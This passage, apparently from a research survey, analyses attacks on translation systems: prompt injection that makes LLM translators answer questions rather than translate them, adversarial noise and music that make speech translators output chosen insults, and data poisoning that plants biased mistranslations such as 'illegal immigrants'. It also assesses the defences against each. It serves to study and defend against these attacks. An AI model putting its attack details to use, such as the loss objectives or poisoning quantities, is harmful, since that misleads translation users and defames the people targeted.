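Without an attack, larger models usually translated more of the questions. Under attack, this pattern sometimes reversed, which researchers call inverse scaling. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German or French, the middle-sized models did best and the largest did much worse. In one example of an attack, the question to translate was why veins look blue. The InstructGPT model with 6.7 billion parameters produced a rough German translation of the question. The model with 175 billion parameters answered it in German, wrongly stating that the blood in veins is rich in oxygen.

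Two later models of the same size translated the whole input, including the instruction not to translate it, so size alone didn't cause the failure. A larger model is better at following instructions, but it must also distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should translate. The researchers suggest that training on computer code or on following instructions may have helped the later models.

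Llama 2 also got worse with size when the prompt contained only the instruction to translate. Adding one example translation largely removed the problem. With the example, larger models did better under attack than smaller ones, or performance dipped at the middle size and then recovered. But Llama 2-chat, which had been trained for conversation, translated ordinary questions worse with an example than without one.

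### A greater weakness with English

The models were also more likely to answer questions written in English. When they translated ordinary questions into English, 90% to 93% of outputs ended with a question mark, averaged over all models, compared with 71% to 75% when they translated from English. Under attack, the average was 62.9% from German to English and 48.6% from English to German. It was 73.4% from French to English and 54.5% from English to French.

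Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in the language the model handles best. However, reversing the direction of translation also changes the language the model writes in, and most of these models write English better than any other language. The averages also cover different models, because the T5 and FLAN-T5 families were tested only on translation from English. This difference can't explain the result for Russian, which neither family was tested on and which had the lowest score for ordinary English questions.

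Later evidence is mixed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) took English attacks designed to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a passport number and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of them less successful. But an automated search had found these attacks in English, so any change of wording might have weakened them. Some attacks that were weak in English became stronger, especially in Chinese.

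### The 2024 translation competition

In their later test suite, Miceli-Barone and Sun applied the attack to systems entered in WMT 2024, an annual translation competition. For comparison, they also tested general language models and commercial online services. The language model GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The last column shows the older question-mark measure for the same attack.

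| Type of system | Translated, no attack | Answered, no attack | Translated, direct attack | Answered, direct attack | Ended with question mark, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% | 62% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 93% | 6% | 65% | 26% | 95% |
| Online services | 91% | 7% | 76% | 14% | 94% |
| Other or unknown designs | 62% | 6% | 40% | 22% | 72% |

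The judge appears to have mislabeled some outputs as answers. Without an attack, practically every output from the online services ended with a question mark, yet the judge classed 7% of them as answers. When the tuned models were attacked, the judge classed 26% of their outputs as answers, but only 5% lacked a question mark. At least 21% of the outputs therefore ended with a question mark and were still classed as answers.

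The 46% for general models is more credible, since 38% of their outputs had no question mark. The advantage of tuned models and online services may therefore be larger than in the judge's figures. The low scores in the last row are partly due to poor translation, because these systems did badly even without an attack.

A more elaborate attack narrowed the gap. The text included what looked like a finished translation, followed by a new task, so that the model might treat the translation as complete. According to the judge, general models answered in 39% of cases, online services in 32% and tuned models in 31%.

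For Czech-to-Ukrainian and Japanese-to-Chinese translation, the researchers also compared attacks in English with attacks in the source language. When the direct attack was in English, online services answered the question 17 percentage points more often, but general models answered it 23 points less often.

The online services were anonymous, so these results don't show how Google Translate performed in 2024 or whether the move to Gemini made it more vulnerable.

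### Answering without being told to

A model may answer a question in the text even if nobody has tried to trick it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, gave models ordinary questions and tasks to translate, 100 of each kind. The prompt labelled the instruction and the input separately. GPT-4o judged whether each output kept the form of the original, for example by checking that a multiple-choice question still had all its options. These are the shares of texts that three of the six models translated properly:

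| Text to translate | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Request for computer code | 82% | 79% | 77% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 70% | 40% | 72% |
| Multiple-choice question about social bias | 44% | 8% | 26% |
| Passage followed by a question about it | 9% | 41% | 7% |

The passages produced the worst results, and the oldest of the three models handled them best. The researchers checked the failures by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the question. The output lengths support this, since most outputs had fewer than 200 tokens, while the texts averaged more than 700.

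Longer passages made the problem worse. GPT-4o translated 31% of texts averaging 362 tokens but only 2% of those averaging 3,007. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the instruction to translate loses influence as the question gets further from it, but their own results cast doubt on this. When they moved the instruction to the end, right after the question, Llama 3.1 70B still translated only 8% of the passages, and its score on requests for code fell from 82% to 8%.

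This failure could affect a teacher who wants an exam translated, or a researcher translating training data for another model. It also complicates the study of attacks, because a system that answers a question after an injected instruction might have answered it anyway. Tests therefore need to include the same question without the instruction. Miceli-Barone and Sun made this comparison and found that their systems rarely answered short questions without it. The LessWrong post reports no such comparison for Google Translate.

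### Stronger prompts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to obey the text. Hwang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question or instruction in the input as text. Its score rose from 70% to 75% on reasoning questions and from 92% to 96% on maths problems, but didn't change on requests for code or questions about bias. On passages, it scored 13%. The paper gives the score without this warning as 9% in one place and 0% in another, so it is unclear how much the warning helped there.

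*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompt designs on six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average estimated probability that an injected instruction succeeds. Translation was the least robust of the four tasks. Its average score rose from 0.265 with the weakest prompt to 0.487 with the strongest, while the score for answering questions about a passage rose from 0.622 to 0.831. If the estimates are accurate, about half the attacks on translation still succeed against the strongest prompt.

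Marking the boundaries of the text was unreliable by itself. Repeating the task after the text and adding an explicit safety rule produced consistent gains. Moving the task to the end instead of repeating it did not help in the tests by Hwang and colleagues.

The larger models again did worse with weak prompts. Averaged over the four tasks, robustness in the Qwen3 family fell from 0.420 for the smallest model to 0.206 for the largest. With the strongest prompt, the largest model did better, scoring 0.837 against 0.516 for the smallest. A large model's ability to follow instructions seems to help whichever side gives the clearer instructions.

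### Example translations and tuning

Including example translations in the prompt doesn't make a model safe, although the Llama 2 results make it look promising. In the 2024 competition, the organisers gave the general models four example translations in every prompt, and under the direct attack those models still answered 46% of the time. The figure might have been higher without the examples.

Tuning a language model for translation seems more effective. The tuned models in the competition were often smaller than the general ones, yet they resisted the direct attack better by both measures. The two groups also differed in their underlying models and prompts, so tuning may not explain the difference. A controlled test would attack the same model before and after tuning.

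Tuning can also make a model ignore instructions the user wants it to follow. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) gave models guidelines for translating social media posts, including an instruction to keep swear words. Tower-7B, a model tuned for translation, produced almost the same output with or without the guidelines. This might protect the model from injected instructions, but it may also cause the model to ignore a user's request for a formal tone or a particular technical term.

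Google Translate is designed only for translation, but it can still follow an injected instruction. Google hasn't said whether it tuned the model or relied on a prompt, so this behavior doesn't show that tuning failed.

### Checking the text and the translation

A service can also check for injected instructions before translating. Qin and colleagues tested several detectors on translation prompts for one model. Those based on the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each part of the input, separated attacked from clean texts almost perfectly. Detectors that used only the text made more mistakes.

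But refusing every text that contains an instruction would make a translator much less useful. Someone may need to translate a manual, or a suspicious message that tells its reader to ignore earlier warnings. Qin and colleagues therefore added a second detector, which predicts whether the model will follow the instruction. On translation, it caught 92.3% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but it also rejected 30.7% of those that the model would have translated correctly.

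Checking the output avoids some of these refusals, but each simple check misses some failures. A language check would miss most of the answers, because models usually answer in the language they were asked to translate into. In the competition, practically all outputs from the tuned models and online services were in the right language, even under the direct attack. A length check would catch a 700-token passage reduced to one sentence, but it would be less reliable for a short question, whose answer may be as long as its translation. Counting question marks works only when the source is a question, and it misses an answer that ends with another question.

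A service could translate the output back and compare it with the source, as some researchers do to measure the damage from word substitutions. In the Google case, this should reveal that an answer had replaced the instruction. If the second translator is also a language model, however, it might follow an instruction that survived the first translation. Using another model to judge the output carries a similar risk, and the competition's judge wrongly flagged about 6% of outputs even without an attack.

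A conventional translator avoids the problem more directly because it has no instruction to override. For this reason, Sun and Miceli-Barone chose mBART-50 to prepare their questions. Google Translate users can get a similar benefit by switching to Classic mode, which Android Authority says does not answer questions. Classic mode may translate less naturally and, if it resembles the conventional translators that Peters and Martins tested, may handle spelling mistakes less well.

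## Noise and music that change a speech translation

Speech translators are vulnerable to the gradient attacks that work on images, since an attacker can change a recording by tiny amounts. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes how Carlini and Wagner used a speech recogniser's gradient to make it transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose. In 2025, two groups with several members in common published white-box attacks on speech translation. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues made translators output an insult that nobody had spoken. In *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, Wu, Liu and colleagues made translators repeat the speech in its original language.

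### From sound to translated text

Liu and colleagues attacked Meta's Seamless family of models and NVIDIA's Canary model. In both, a speech encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder then generates the translation, as in a text translator. The decoder receives a start token and a token that specifies the output language before it generates the first word.

Canary outputs only text, which a separate program can read aloud. Seamless can also output speech, but it builds the speech from features it computes while generating the text. An attack therefore only has to target the text, because changing the text also changes the spoken translation.

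The attacker picks a sentence, translates it into several languages and looks for one perturbation δ that makes the model output the sentence in all of them:

minimise Σₗ Σₘ −log p(tₗ,ₘ | x + δ, l, z₁, …, zₘ₋₁) over δ

Here x is the original recording, l is an output language and tₗ,ₘ is the m-th token of the target sentence in that language. The model has already output the tokens z₁ to zₘ₋₁. The term for a target token is 4.6 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

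At each step, the software scales δ so that no sample of the recording changes by more than ε. It then filters out everything in δ below 1,000 Hz or above 4,000 Hz.

### Why more languages help

The encoder processes the recording once, and the decoder starts from the same vectors for every output language. If the perturbation moves those vectors towards the meaning of the target sentence, the decoder should produce that sentence in every language. But a perturbation may also work by exploiting a quirk in how the model writes English, which wouldn't help in Spanish.

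Suppose one change to the sound lowers the English loss by 3 and raises the Mandarin loss by 2, while another lowers both by 2. An attacker who optimises only for English prefers the first. An attacker who optimises for the sum of the two losses prefers the second, which lowers the total by 4 instead of 1. The second is also more likely to work on a language that the attacker left out.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Seamless Large with twelve recordings, two in each of six languages. They paired each recording with five short targets, such as "Are you insane?", which makes 60 attempts for each output language. These are the successes at the default strength, ε = 0.1:

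| Languages used in the attack | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |

No attack in the table used Spanish or Italian, yet success in Spanish rose from 22 to 55. Adding Mandarin raised success in Italian from 14 to 34, although the two languages share very little vocabulary. This supports the idea that the perturbation moves towards a shared meaning. Adding French, which is closely related to both Italian and Spanish, gained only four more successes in each.

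Some of the improvement may come from a longer search rather than from the added languages. The search stops when the model outputs the target in every language the attacker is using, so an attack on four languages can't stop as early as an attack on one. The extra steps might themselves make the attack work better in other languages. The study doesn't report running the English attack for just as long, which would separate the two effects.

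An attempt counted as a success if the translation was close enough in meaning to the target. The researchers set the threshold by having ChatGPT write six paraphrases of each target and taking the lowest similarity score among them. Accepting paraphrases is sensible, since "You should be ashamed" insults the listener as much as "Shame on you", but the threshold seems to be easier to reach in some languages than in others. With the English-only attack, German translations were on average less similar to the target than Mandarin ones (0.30 against 0.39, where 1 is identical), yet German had more successes. For Spanish, the average similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.74 as the number of attack languages increased from one to four, so the improvement doesn't depend on the threshold.

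The researchers also used the model to reword each target. They translated it back and forth through several languages and kept the most common version, which turned "Are you insane?" into "Are you crazy?" The new wording made the attack more effective, especially in languages it hadn't used.

### Other models and quieter noise

The attack succeeded in 49 to 57 of 60 attempts on each of the four versions of Seamless when English was the only attack language. The English-only attack worked less often on Canary, succeeding in 4 of 10 attempts in English and 3 of 10 in Spanish. When the attack used all four of Canary's languages, it succeeded in at least 9 of 10 attempts in each language.

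The researchers had access to each of these models, so the results show that the method works on several designs, but not that a recording made to fool Seamless would also fool Canary or the translator behind a video site's subtitles.

The attack on Seamless Large succeeded in 59 of 60 cases when ε was raised to 0.5, and in 32 when it was lowered to 0.01. A larger ε makes the attack more reliable but also makes the noise easier for people to hear.

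### Can people hear the noise?

Liu and colleagues measured audible damage from perturbations they call imperceptible. They used PESQ, a standard formula that estimates how listeners would rate a damaged recording by comparing it with the original. Scores run from about 1, for very bad speech, to about 4.5, for speech with no audible damage. At the default strength, the altered recordings averaged 1.41. Even at ε = 0.01, where the attack failed almost half the time, they averaged only 2.37.

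The researchers also argue that their noise harms speech less than random noise of the same strength. On PESQ, the difference at the default strength is tiny, and its direction depends on the attack languages. With the English-only attack, random noise scored slightly better, at 1.45. At ε = 0.01, random noise scored 2.66. At the default strength, the adversarial noise has a clear advantage only in preserving the speaker's voice as measured by Seamless's own speaker encoder, where its similarity score was 0.42 against 0.15 for random noise. On an independent measure of the voice, the scores were 0.61 and 0.59.

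In a listening test, 20 people rated the altered speech from 1 to 5, where 2 means defects make it difficult to understand, 3 means it is understandable, and 4 means it is clear with at most minor defects. The researchers conclude that most perturbations at the default strength do not significantly affect how people perceive the content. That may well be true, but people can understand speech through a lot of hiss. The test compared the altered speech with speech covered in white noise, and didn't measure whether listeners could tell an altered recording from a clean one.

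Hiding the noise better would take a different kind of limit. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* describes a later attack on speech recognisers that used psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds of similar pitch inaudible. Liu and colleagues instead limit the noise to a fixed frequency band, which includes the frequencies to which human ears are most sensitive.

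### Music with a hidden sentence

An attacker can avoid this problem by using a sound that people expect to hear. Liu and colleagues noticed that speech translators turn music into sentences even when it contains no speech, so they set out to generate music that a translator would render as an insult.

The music attack uses a diffusion model that turns random noise into music, guided by a text prompt, chords and a beat. The attacker generates a piece, runs it through the translator and measures the loss against the target sentence. The attacker then traces the loss back through the translator and the music generator, and adjusts the starting noise and the parts of the generator that process the chords and beat. The prompt stays the same, and a penalty keeps the starting noise close to ordinary random noise.

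There is no original recording to preserve, so the limit ε doesn't apply and the music can be as loud as the attacker likes. But translation models produce less confident output for music than for speech. The loss therefore includes an extra term that rewards a high raw score for each target token, to make the output more stable.

The researchers made music for ten target sentences. On Seamless Large, the English attack succeeded with nine sentences in English and four in Spanish, and using four attack languages raised both figures to ten. Techno, classical and orchestral prompts each had eight to ten successes in English. On Canary, the English attack succeeded with seven of the ten sentences. These samples are small, so a difference of one or two successes means little.

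The attacker has to compute the noise separately for every recording but can add a finished piece of music to any number of videos. The 20 listeners gave the music high ratings, but their scale measured how unpleasant it was, and the comparison was again white noise. The ratings suggest that people would tolerate the music in the background. The main tests don't show whether it would still produce the insult while someone is talking over it, because the translator received the music alone.

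### Through a loudspeaker

Music used to attack a live conversation or a conference has to work after a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone records it. Liu and colleagues prepared for this by adding random echoes, recorded speech and faint noise during the optimisation, much as the designers of stop-sign stickers averaged over camera views.

The researchers played the music in a small room, with the loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or a phone. Across both models and all output languages, the music produced the target translation in 667 of 1,200 plays (56%). Results for individual languages ranged from 25 to 47 of 60. Each set of 60 plays used only six pieces of music, played repeatedly, so the results are better evidence about those pieces than about how often a new one would work.

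Half a metre is close for a conference room, and the published description doesn't mention anyone speaking during the tests. The researchers also played only the music through a loudspeaker, so there is no evidence that the noise added to speech would still work when played that way.

### Making the translator stop translating

Wu and colleagues chose an easier goal. Seamless either transcribes or translates speech, depending on the language token. Given English speech, it transcribes if the token is English and translates if the token is French.

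The token doesn't fully suppress transcription. When Seamless was translating from English to French, the correct French token had an average raw score of 15.1, the matching English token 7.4 and the average token 1.1. Each point of difference multiplies the ratio of the probabilities by about 2.7, so by these averages the English token is about 2,200 times less probable than the French one, and an average token more than a million times less. Normal users would never see the English word, but an attacker has to raise its score much less than an arbitrary word's to make it appear.

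The attacker first runs the model as a transcriber and records its probabilities for the first five tokens, then alters the sound until the model gives similar probabilities when told to translate. Five tokens are usually enough because the model continues in the language it has started. The exceptions tend to be sentences that begin with a name. After "Tom and Jerry", the model could continue in either language, and in one failed attempt it went back to French. A second term in the loss therefore reduces the decoder's attention to the language token.

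On six collections of speech, the attack made Seamless M4T v2 produce output in the original language in 86% to 100% of cases. Leaving out the two special terms lowered the average success rate only from 93.5% to 90.8%, so most of the attack's success comes from the choice of goal.

The paper's main result is a success rate of 87.5% with a limit of 0.001. But in the published algorithm, the added sound begins as a snippet of background music with an amplitude of 0.1, and the limit applies only to changes in that snippet. Thirty listeners gave the altered recordings an average of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the originals, which is a fairly mild drop. This is better evidence than the other study's listening test because the listeners also rated the originals.

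Wu and colleagues argue that current models are too robust for attacks on meaning to work, because an older method rarely changed the sense of a translation. But their test was weak, because they stopped the method as soon as the first token changed. The insults show that a stronger attack can replace the meaning completely.

They also designed a one-second sound that an attacker can play after someone finishes speaking, without knowing what they said. It can affect the whole translation because the encoder processes the entire recording before the decoder starts. Trained on all four collections of speech, the sound worked on 73% to 90% of recordings, depending on the collection. In a meeting room, with the attacker's phone a metre from the speaker, it worked 40% of the time when it was 10 decibels louder than the speaker, 10% at the same volume and never when it was 10 decibels quieter.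 The researchers hadn't optimised it for a room, but a sound 10 decibels louder than the speaker would be obvious to everyone present.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

Newer attacks on speech recognition need less access to the target system. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses a public recogniser to build the recording and never queries the target. The attack changes the features that a speech encoder extracts and then turns them back into sound, instead of adding noise to the waveform.

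In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) introduce GATAS, a method that searches for recordings that sound natural but that a speech recogniser gets wrong. It creates them by blending a speech synthesiser's internal representations of speech sounds, and it needs no gradients from the recogniser. They report a 98% success rate.

A translator that transcribes speech and then translates the transcript would pass such errors on. However, GATAS searches for any serious error, which is easier than producing a chosen insult. Neither project tested translation.

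### Cleaning the sound

Adversarial noise depends on fine detail, so a service might destroy it by processing the recording before translation. Liu and colleagues tried five common methods against their English attack on Seamless Large:

| Processing | Successes with noise, of 60 | Successes with music, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 9 |
| Removing frequencies above 6 kHz | 35 | 8 |
| MP3 compression | 27 | 8 |
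| 8-bit quantisation | 12 | 4 |
| Adding faint noise | 45 | 7 |
| Resampling at 12 kHz | 21 | 4 |

Quantisation, which rounds each sample to one of 256 levels, stopped most of the insults but didn't restore the original sentence, so viewers would usually get a different wrong translation. The similarity between the translation and the speaker's words rose only from 0.03 to 0.14, while two pairs of unrelated sentences in the paper score 0.05 and 0.09.

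The likely reason is that the noise can be much larger than the rounding steps. If samples range from −1 to 1, the 256 levels are about 0.008 apart, so noise of up to 0.1 spans about a dozen levels in each direction. Rounding leaves most of this noise in place and only blurs its exact shape. That may be enough to stop the attack from producing a particular sentence, but the encoder still receives badly damaged speech. The study doesn't report how quantisation affects the translation of clean recordings, which a service would need to know before using it on everyone's speech.

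The same rounding hardly protected against the attack that prevents translation. Wu and colleagues found that 84% of their altered recordings still worked after quantisation with a setting of 256, and 48% still worked after MP3 compression. Rounding may protect less against this attack because making a model transcribe speech instead of translating it takes less precision than making it output a particular sentence.

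Diffusion purification worked better. It adds noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to restore clean speech. Afterwards, only 15% of the altered recordings still worked as attacks, and 30% of those with the one-second sound. But cleaning a clip of about 7.5 seconds took 39 seconds on average, compared with one second to translate it. That delay is too long for live interpreting, though a video site could perhaps accept it for a few suspicious uploads.

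None of these tests used an attacker who had planned for the processing. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested language models that take audio input and found that shifting the recording defeated attacks that hadn't allowed for shifts, but attacks optimised with shifts still worked. Noise reduction stopped the attack completely when a phone had recorded it from a loudspeaker, but 70% of attempts still succeeded when the model received the original file. A defence that works on sound recorded in a room may therefore fail on an uploaded file.

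### Checking the output and retraining the model

A service can easily detect a translation in the wrong language with a language classifier, which Wu and colleagues' attack uses to decide when it has succeeded. Wu and colleagues advise against the more drastic step of blocking every token from other languages, because languages share many word pieces and a good translation may keep a foreign word.

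Detecting an insult in the right language requires a different check. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists two checks for speech recognisers. One compares the transcript of a whole recording with transcripts of its parts, and the other compares the outputs of several recognisers. A perturbation built for one translator might not fool a separate recogniser, whose transcript would then show that the speaker had said something else. Music without speech should be even easier to catch, because a service could decline to translate a recording if it detects no voice. Neither group tested such checks against its attack.

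*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) trains speech translators to handle altered input without the work of making adversarial recordings. It takes sentences with changed word endings, mixes their text vectors with vectors from clean speech and trains the model to translate the mixture correctly. This prepares a translator for unusual grammar rather than for optimised noise. The training also leaves the speech encoder unchanged, so noise that makes the encoder send misleading vectors to the decoder would still do so.

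## Hidden triggers planted in training, in a translator and in a robot's planner

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour in the model during training, and an ordinary-looking input triggers it later, perhaps long after the attacker has lost access to the system. Most of the attacks described so far alter only the model's input. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), who study backdoors in robots controlled by a language model, distinguish them from attacks that manipulate the prompt of an unaltered model at run time.

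Attackers usually plant these triggers by data poisoning. They add training examples that pair a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, with a wrong output, and the model learns to link the two. It behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary quality tests don't reveal the attack.

### A mistranslation planted on the web

In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who has no direct access to the translator's training data and knows nothing about the translator except that its developers collect translated sentences from the web. The attacker can, however, publish web pages.

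To make a poisoned pair, the attacker takes a correct German-English sentence pair that contains the trigger, keeps the German and changes a word or two of the English. In one of the two main cases, the attacker translates the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". In the other, the attacker adds "illegal" before "immigrants" in the English, with no equivalent in the German. The rest of the translation is still good, which helps the pair get past software that discards bad translations.

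The researchers tested this with 48 pairs of German and English news pages from the UN refugee agency. They added one poisoned sentence pair to each pair of pages and ran the pages through Bitextor, the software used to build one of the largest public collections of translated sentences. With a strict quality filter, Bitextor extracted 47.9% of the poisoned pairs of 20 to 30 words, and 35.2% on average across short, medium and long pairs. It extracted 42.3% of unaltered pairs inserted in the same way, so the mistranslation made only a modest difference.

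This test ran offline. Xu and colleagues assumed that a crawler would find and archive the attacker's pages, which they consider realistic because public web archives often include blogs.

### A tiny share of the data, a large share of the phrase

For the largest test, the researchers retrained the German-English system that won the 2019 WMT translation competition, using 29.6 million sentence pairs and a varying number of poisoned pairs for "immigrant". An attack succeeded if the system produced the exact planted phrase when translating a sentence that contained the German word. The third column gives the poisoned pairs as a share of all training pairs that contain the trigger, calculated from the published counts.

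| Poisoned pairs | Share of all training data | Share of pairs with the trigger | Attack success | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | not reported | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 7% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 14% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 24% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The paper's main result is an attack success rate above 50% with 0.006% of the training data poisoned, or 600 pairs in 10 million. This result corresponds to the table row with 2,048 poisoned pairs, which is closer to 690 in 10 million. BLEU scores hardly change, so a developer who checks only general translation quality would see nothing wrong.

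The share of all training data makes the attack look easier than it is, because most of the 29.6 million pairs have nothing to do with immigrants. The poison competes only with correct pairs that contain the same word. Suppose there are n_c correct pairs and n_p poisoned ones, and the model can't tell from the rest of the sentence which kind it is translating. If q is the probability it gives to "illegal" at that point, training minimises

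−n_p · log q − n_c · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = n_p / (n_p + n_c). A translator that always picks the more probable wording would then ignore the poison until it made up half the pairs, and follow it every time after that.

The attack on the large system succeeded with a much smaller share of poisoned pairs, about a quarter. One possible reason is that the researchers drew their test sentences from the same pool as the sentences they poisoned, so the test sentences may have been more similar to the poisoned pairs than to the correct ones. The researchers also removed 3,512 of the 9,868 correct pairs from the training data because those pairs appeared in their attack sets. With all the correct pairs included, the 2,048 poisoned pairs would have made up 17% of the total instead of 24%, and the success rate would probably have been lower.

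Experiments on a small system, trained on about 197,000 pairs from talks, show the competition more directly. With no correct pairs for "help refugees" in the data, 16 poisoned pairs gave the attack a success rate above 60%. For "immigrant", adding 16 correct pairs roughly doubled the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needed to reach 80%. The simple formula fails here too. It depends only on the ratio of correct to poisoned pairs, but when the researchers kept the two numbers equal and increased both, the success rate rose.

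Rare phrases are therefore the easiest targets. Xu and colleagues give as examples a newly prominent politician and a new term such as "COVID-19", which may have few or no correct translations in the training data. They also attached a fake web address to organisations' names and the word "fraud" to famous people's names. These attacks generally worked with 32 poisoned pairs each.

Targeting common words takes more work. The researchers estimate that an attacker might need dozens of web pages to plant 4,096 pairs. At the best extraction rate in their test, the attacker would have to publish about 8,600 pairs for that many to survive, or about 170 on each of 50 pages. The test put only one pair on each page, so it doesn't show that pairs would survive extraction from pages packed with near-identical phrases.

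### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Many developers start with a translator that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of text from their own field. Xu and colleagues poisoned the original training and the fine-tuning separately.

Fine-tuning on clean news commentary removed most of the effect of poison planted in the first stage. Averaged over all the amounts of poison tested, the small system then produced the planted phrase in at most 3% of cases. The rate peaked when the clean data contained eight correct translation pairs for the trigger. With four or fewer, the system often failed to produce the word "immigrant" at all, so it couldn't produce "illegal immigrant" either. With 16 or more, it mostly produced the correct translation.

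Correct translations learned in the first stage also had less influence after fine-tuning. When the researchers trained a system on up to 8,192 correct pairs and then fine-tuned it on poisoned data, the attack worked better than when they mixed the same correct and poisoned pairs in one round of training. The released version of the 2019 competition winner, fine-tuned on the collection of talks, produced the planted phrase nearly 80% of the time after only 32 poisoned pairs. The same design trained from scratch needed more than 2,048. The talks originally contained only 33 correct pairs for "immigrant", so there were few correct examples to counter the poisoned ones at that stage.

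A company that fine-tunes a translator should therefore worry most about the small collection it adds itself. This is encouraging, since a few hundred thousand sentence pairs are far easier to check than 30 million. But the attacker in these tests did not try to make the poison survive fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker with access to a text classifier's parameters managed this.

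### Poisoning text in one language

The web-page attack requires matching sentences in two languages. Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can succeed with text in only one. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) summarises and reproduces that study. The single-language attack exploits back-translation, a common way to get more training data. To improve a German-English translator, developers collect ordinary English text, have a second system translate it into German, and train on the resulting pairs.

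The simpler version of the attack, injection, adds the unwanted word next to the trigger in many English sentences. The second system will usually translate both words into German, so the German and English sentences match. The translator still learns that the two words belong together in English and may write both when the German contains only one.

The other version, smuggling, uses the tendency of translation systems to leave words out. The attacker places the unwanted word where the second system is likely to drop it. The developers' own software then produces a pair in which only the English contains the word, like the pairs Xu and colleagues would have written by hand. In the 2022 tests, with 1,024 poisoned sentences, smuggling succeeded 63.8% of the time in translation from both German and Czech into English. Injecting a single word succeeded 34.1% of the time from German and 38.4%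 from Czech.

### Looking for words that don't belong

Wang and colleagues also designed a filter, called DOA, that searches the training data for poisoned examples before training begins. It relies on two signs that often occur together: the planted English has no counterpart in the source sentence, and it makes the English sentence less natural.

DOA first uses alignment software to match the words in each sentence pair, and lists the phrase pairs this produces. For each frequent phrase pair, it samples sentences that contain it, deletes or replaces the phrase's English words, and uses a language model to score each sentence before and after the change. If enough of the sentences become more fluent, DOA treats the phrase pair as poison and removes every sentence pair that contains it.

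These are the attack success rates with and without the filter, averaged over several triggers. A nonsense trigger is a meaningless word that the attacker adds to the source sentence.

| Attack | From German, no filter | From German, DOA | From Czech, no filter | From Czech, DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word added | 89.1% | 20.0% | 89.3% | 23.3% |
| Longer phrase added | 83.0% | 41.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
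| One word replaced | 57.9% | 40.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |
| Nonsense trigger, one word added | 46.2% | 27.7% | 91.2% | 0% |
| Nonsense trigger, longer phrase added | 89.0% | 0% | 55.8% | 36.8% |
| One word smuggled in | 63.8% | 10.7% | 63.8% | 32.3% |

DOA's averages combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures. When the attack added a longer phrase to translations from German, DOA stopped it almost completely for most triggers but missed the poisoned pairs for "vaccine" and "immigrant". In the corresponding test from Czech, DOA found only 2% of the poisoned pairs.

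Replacing a word, as in "stop refugees", was hard to catch. The altered sentence is good English, so deleting or changing the planted word doesn't make it more fluent. DOA found 11.5% of these pairs in the German data and 7.8% in the Czech. Most of the sentence pairs it removed were harmless, but there were only a few hundred of them, and removing them didn't lower BLEU.

The attackers in these tests didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could choose wording that reads naturally, and the results for replaced words suggest this would work. The tests of DOA also didn't include an attack that Wallace and colleagues had published, in which the poisoned sentences never mention the trigger phrase, though designing those sentences requires the model's parameters.

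Xu and colleagues suggest a different protection, adding verified correct translation pairs for names and phrases that an attacker is likely to target. Their results support this, but the developer has to guess the targets in advance and supply enough correct pairs to outweigh the poisoned ones.

All these experiments used conventional translators, each for a single language pair. A translator built on a large language model usually goes through general training and then tuning. If poisoned data has the same effect there, the tuning data would again be the more sensitive part, but these experiments didn't test that.

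### A robot that plans with a tuned language model

Researchers at Binghamton University attacked the tuning stage of a language model that plans tasks for a robot (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025, *MuTRAP*). They presented the attack at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. Unlike a VLA, which outputs movements, the planner receives a task such as "make coffee" and writes a list of steps, such as finding a cup and picking it up, for other software to carry out.

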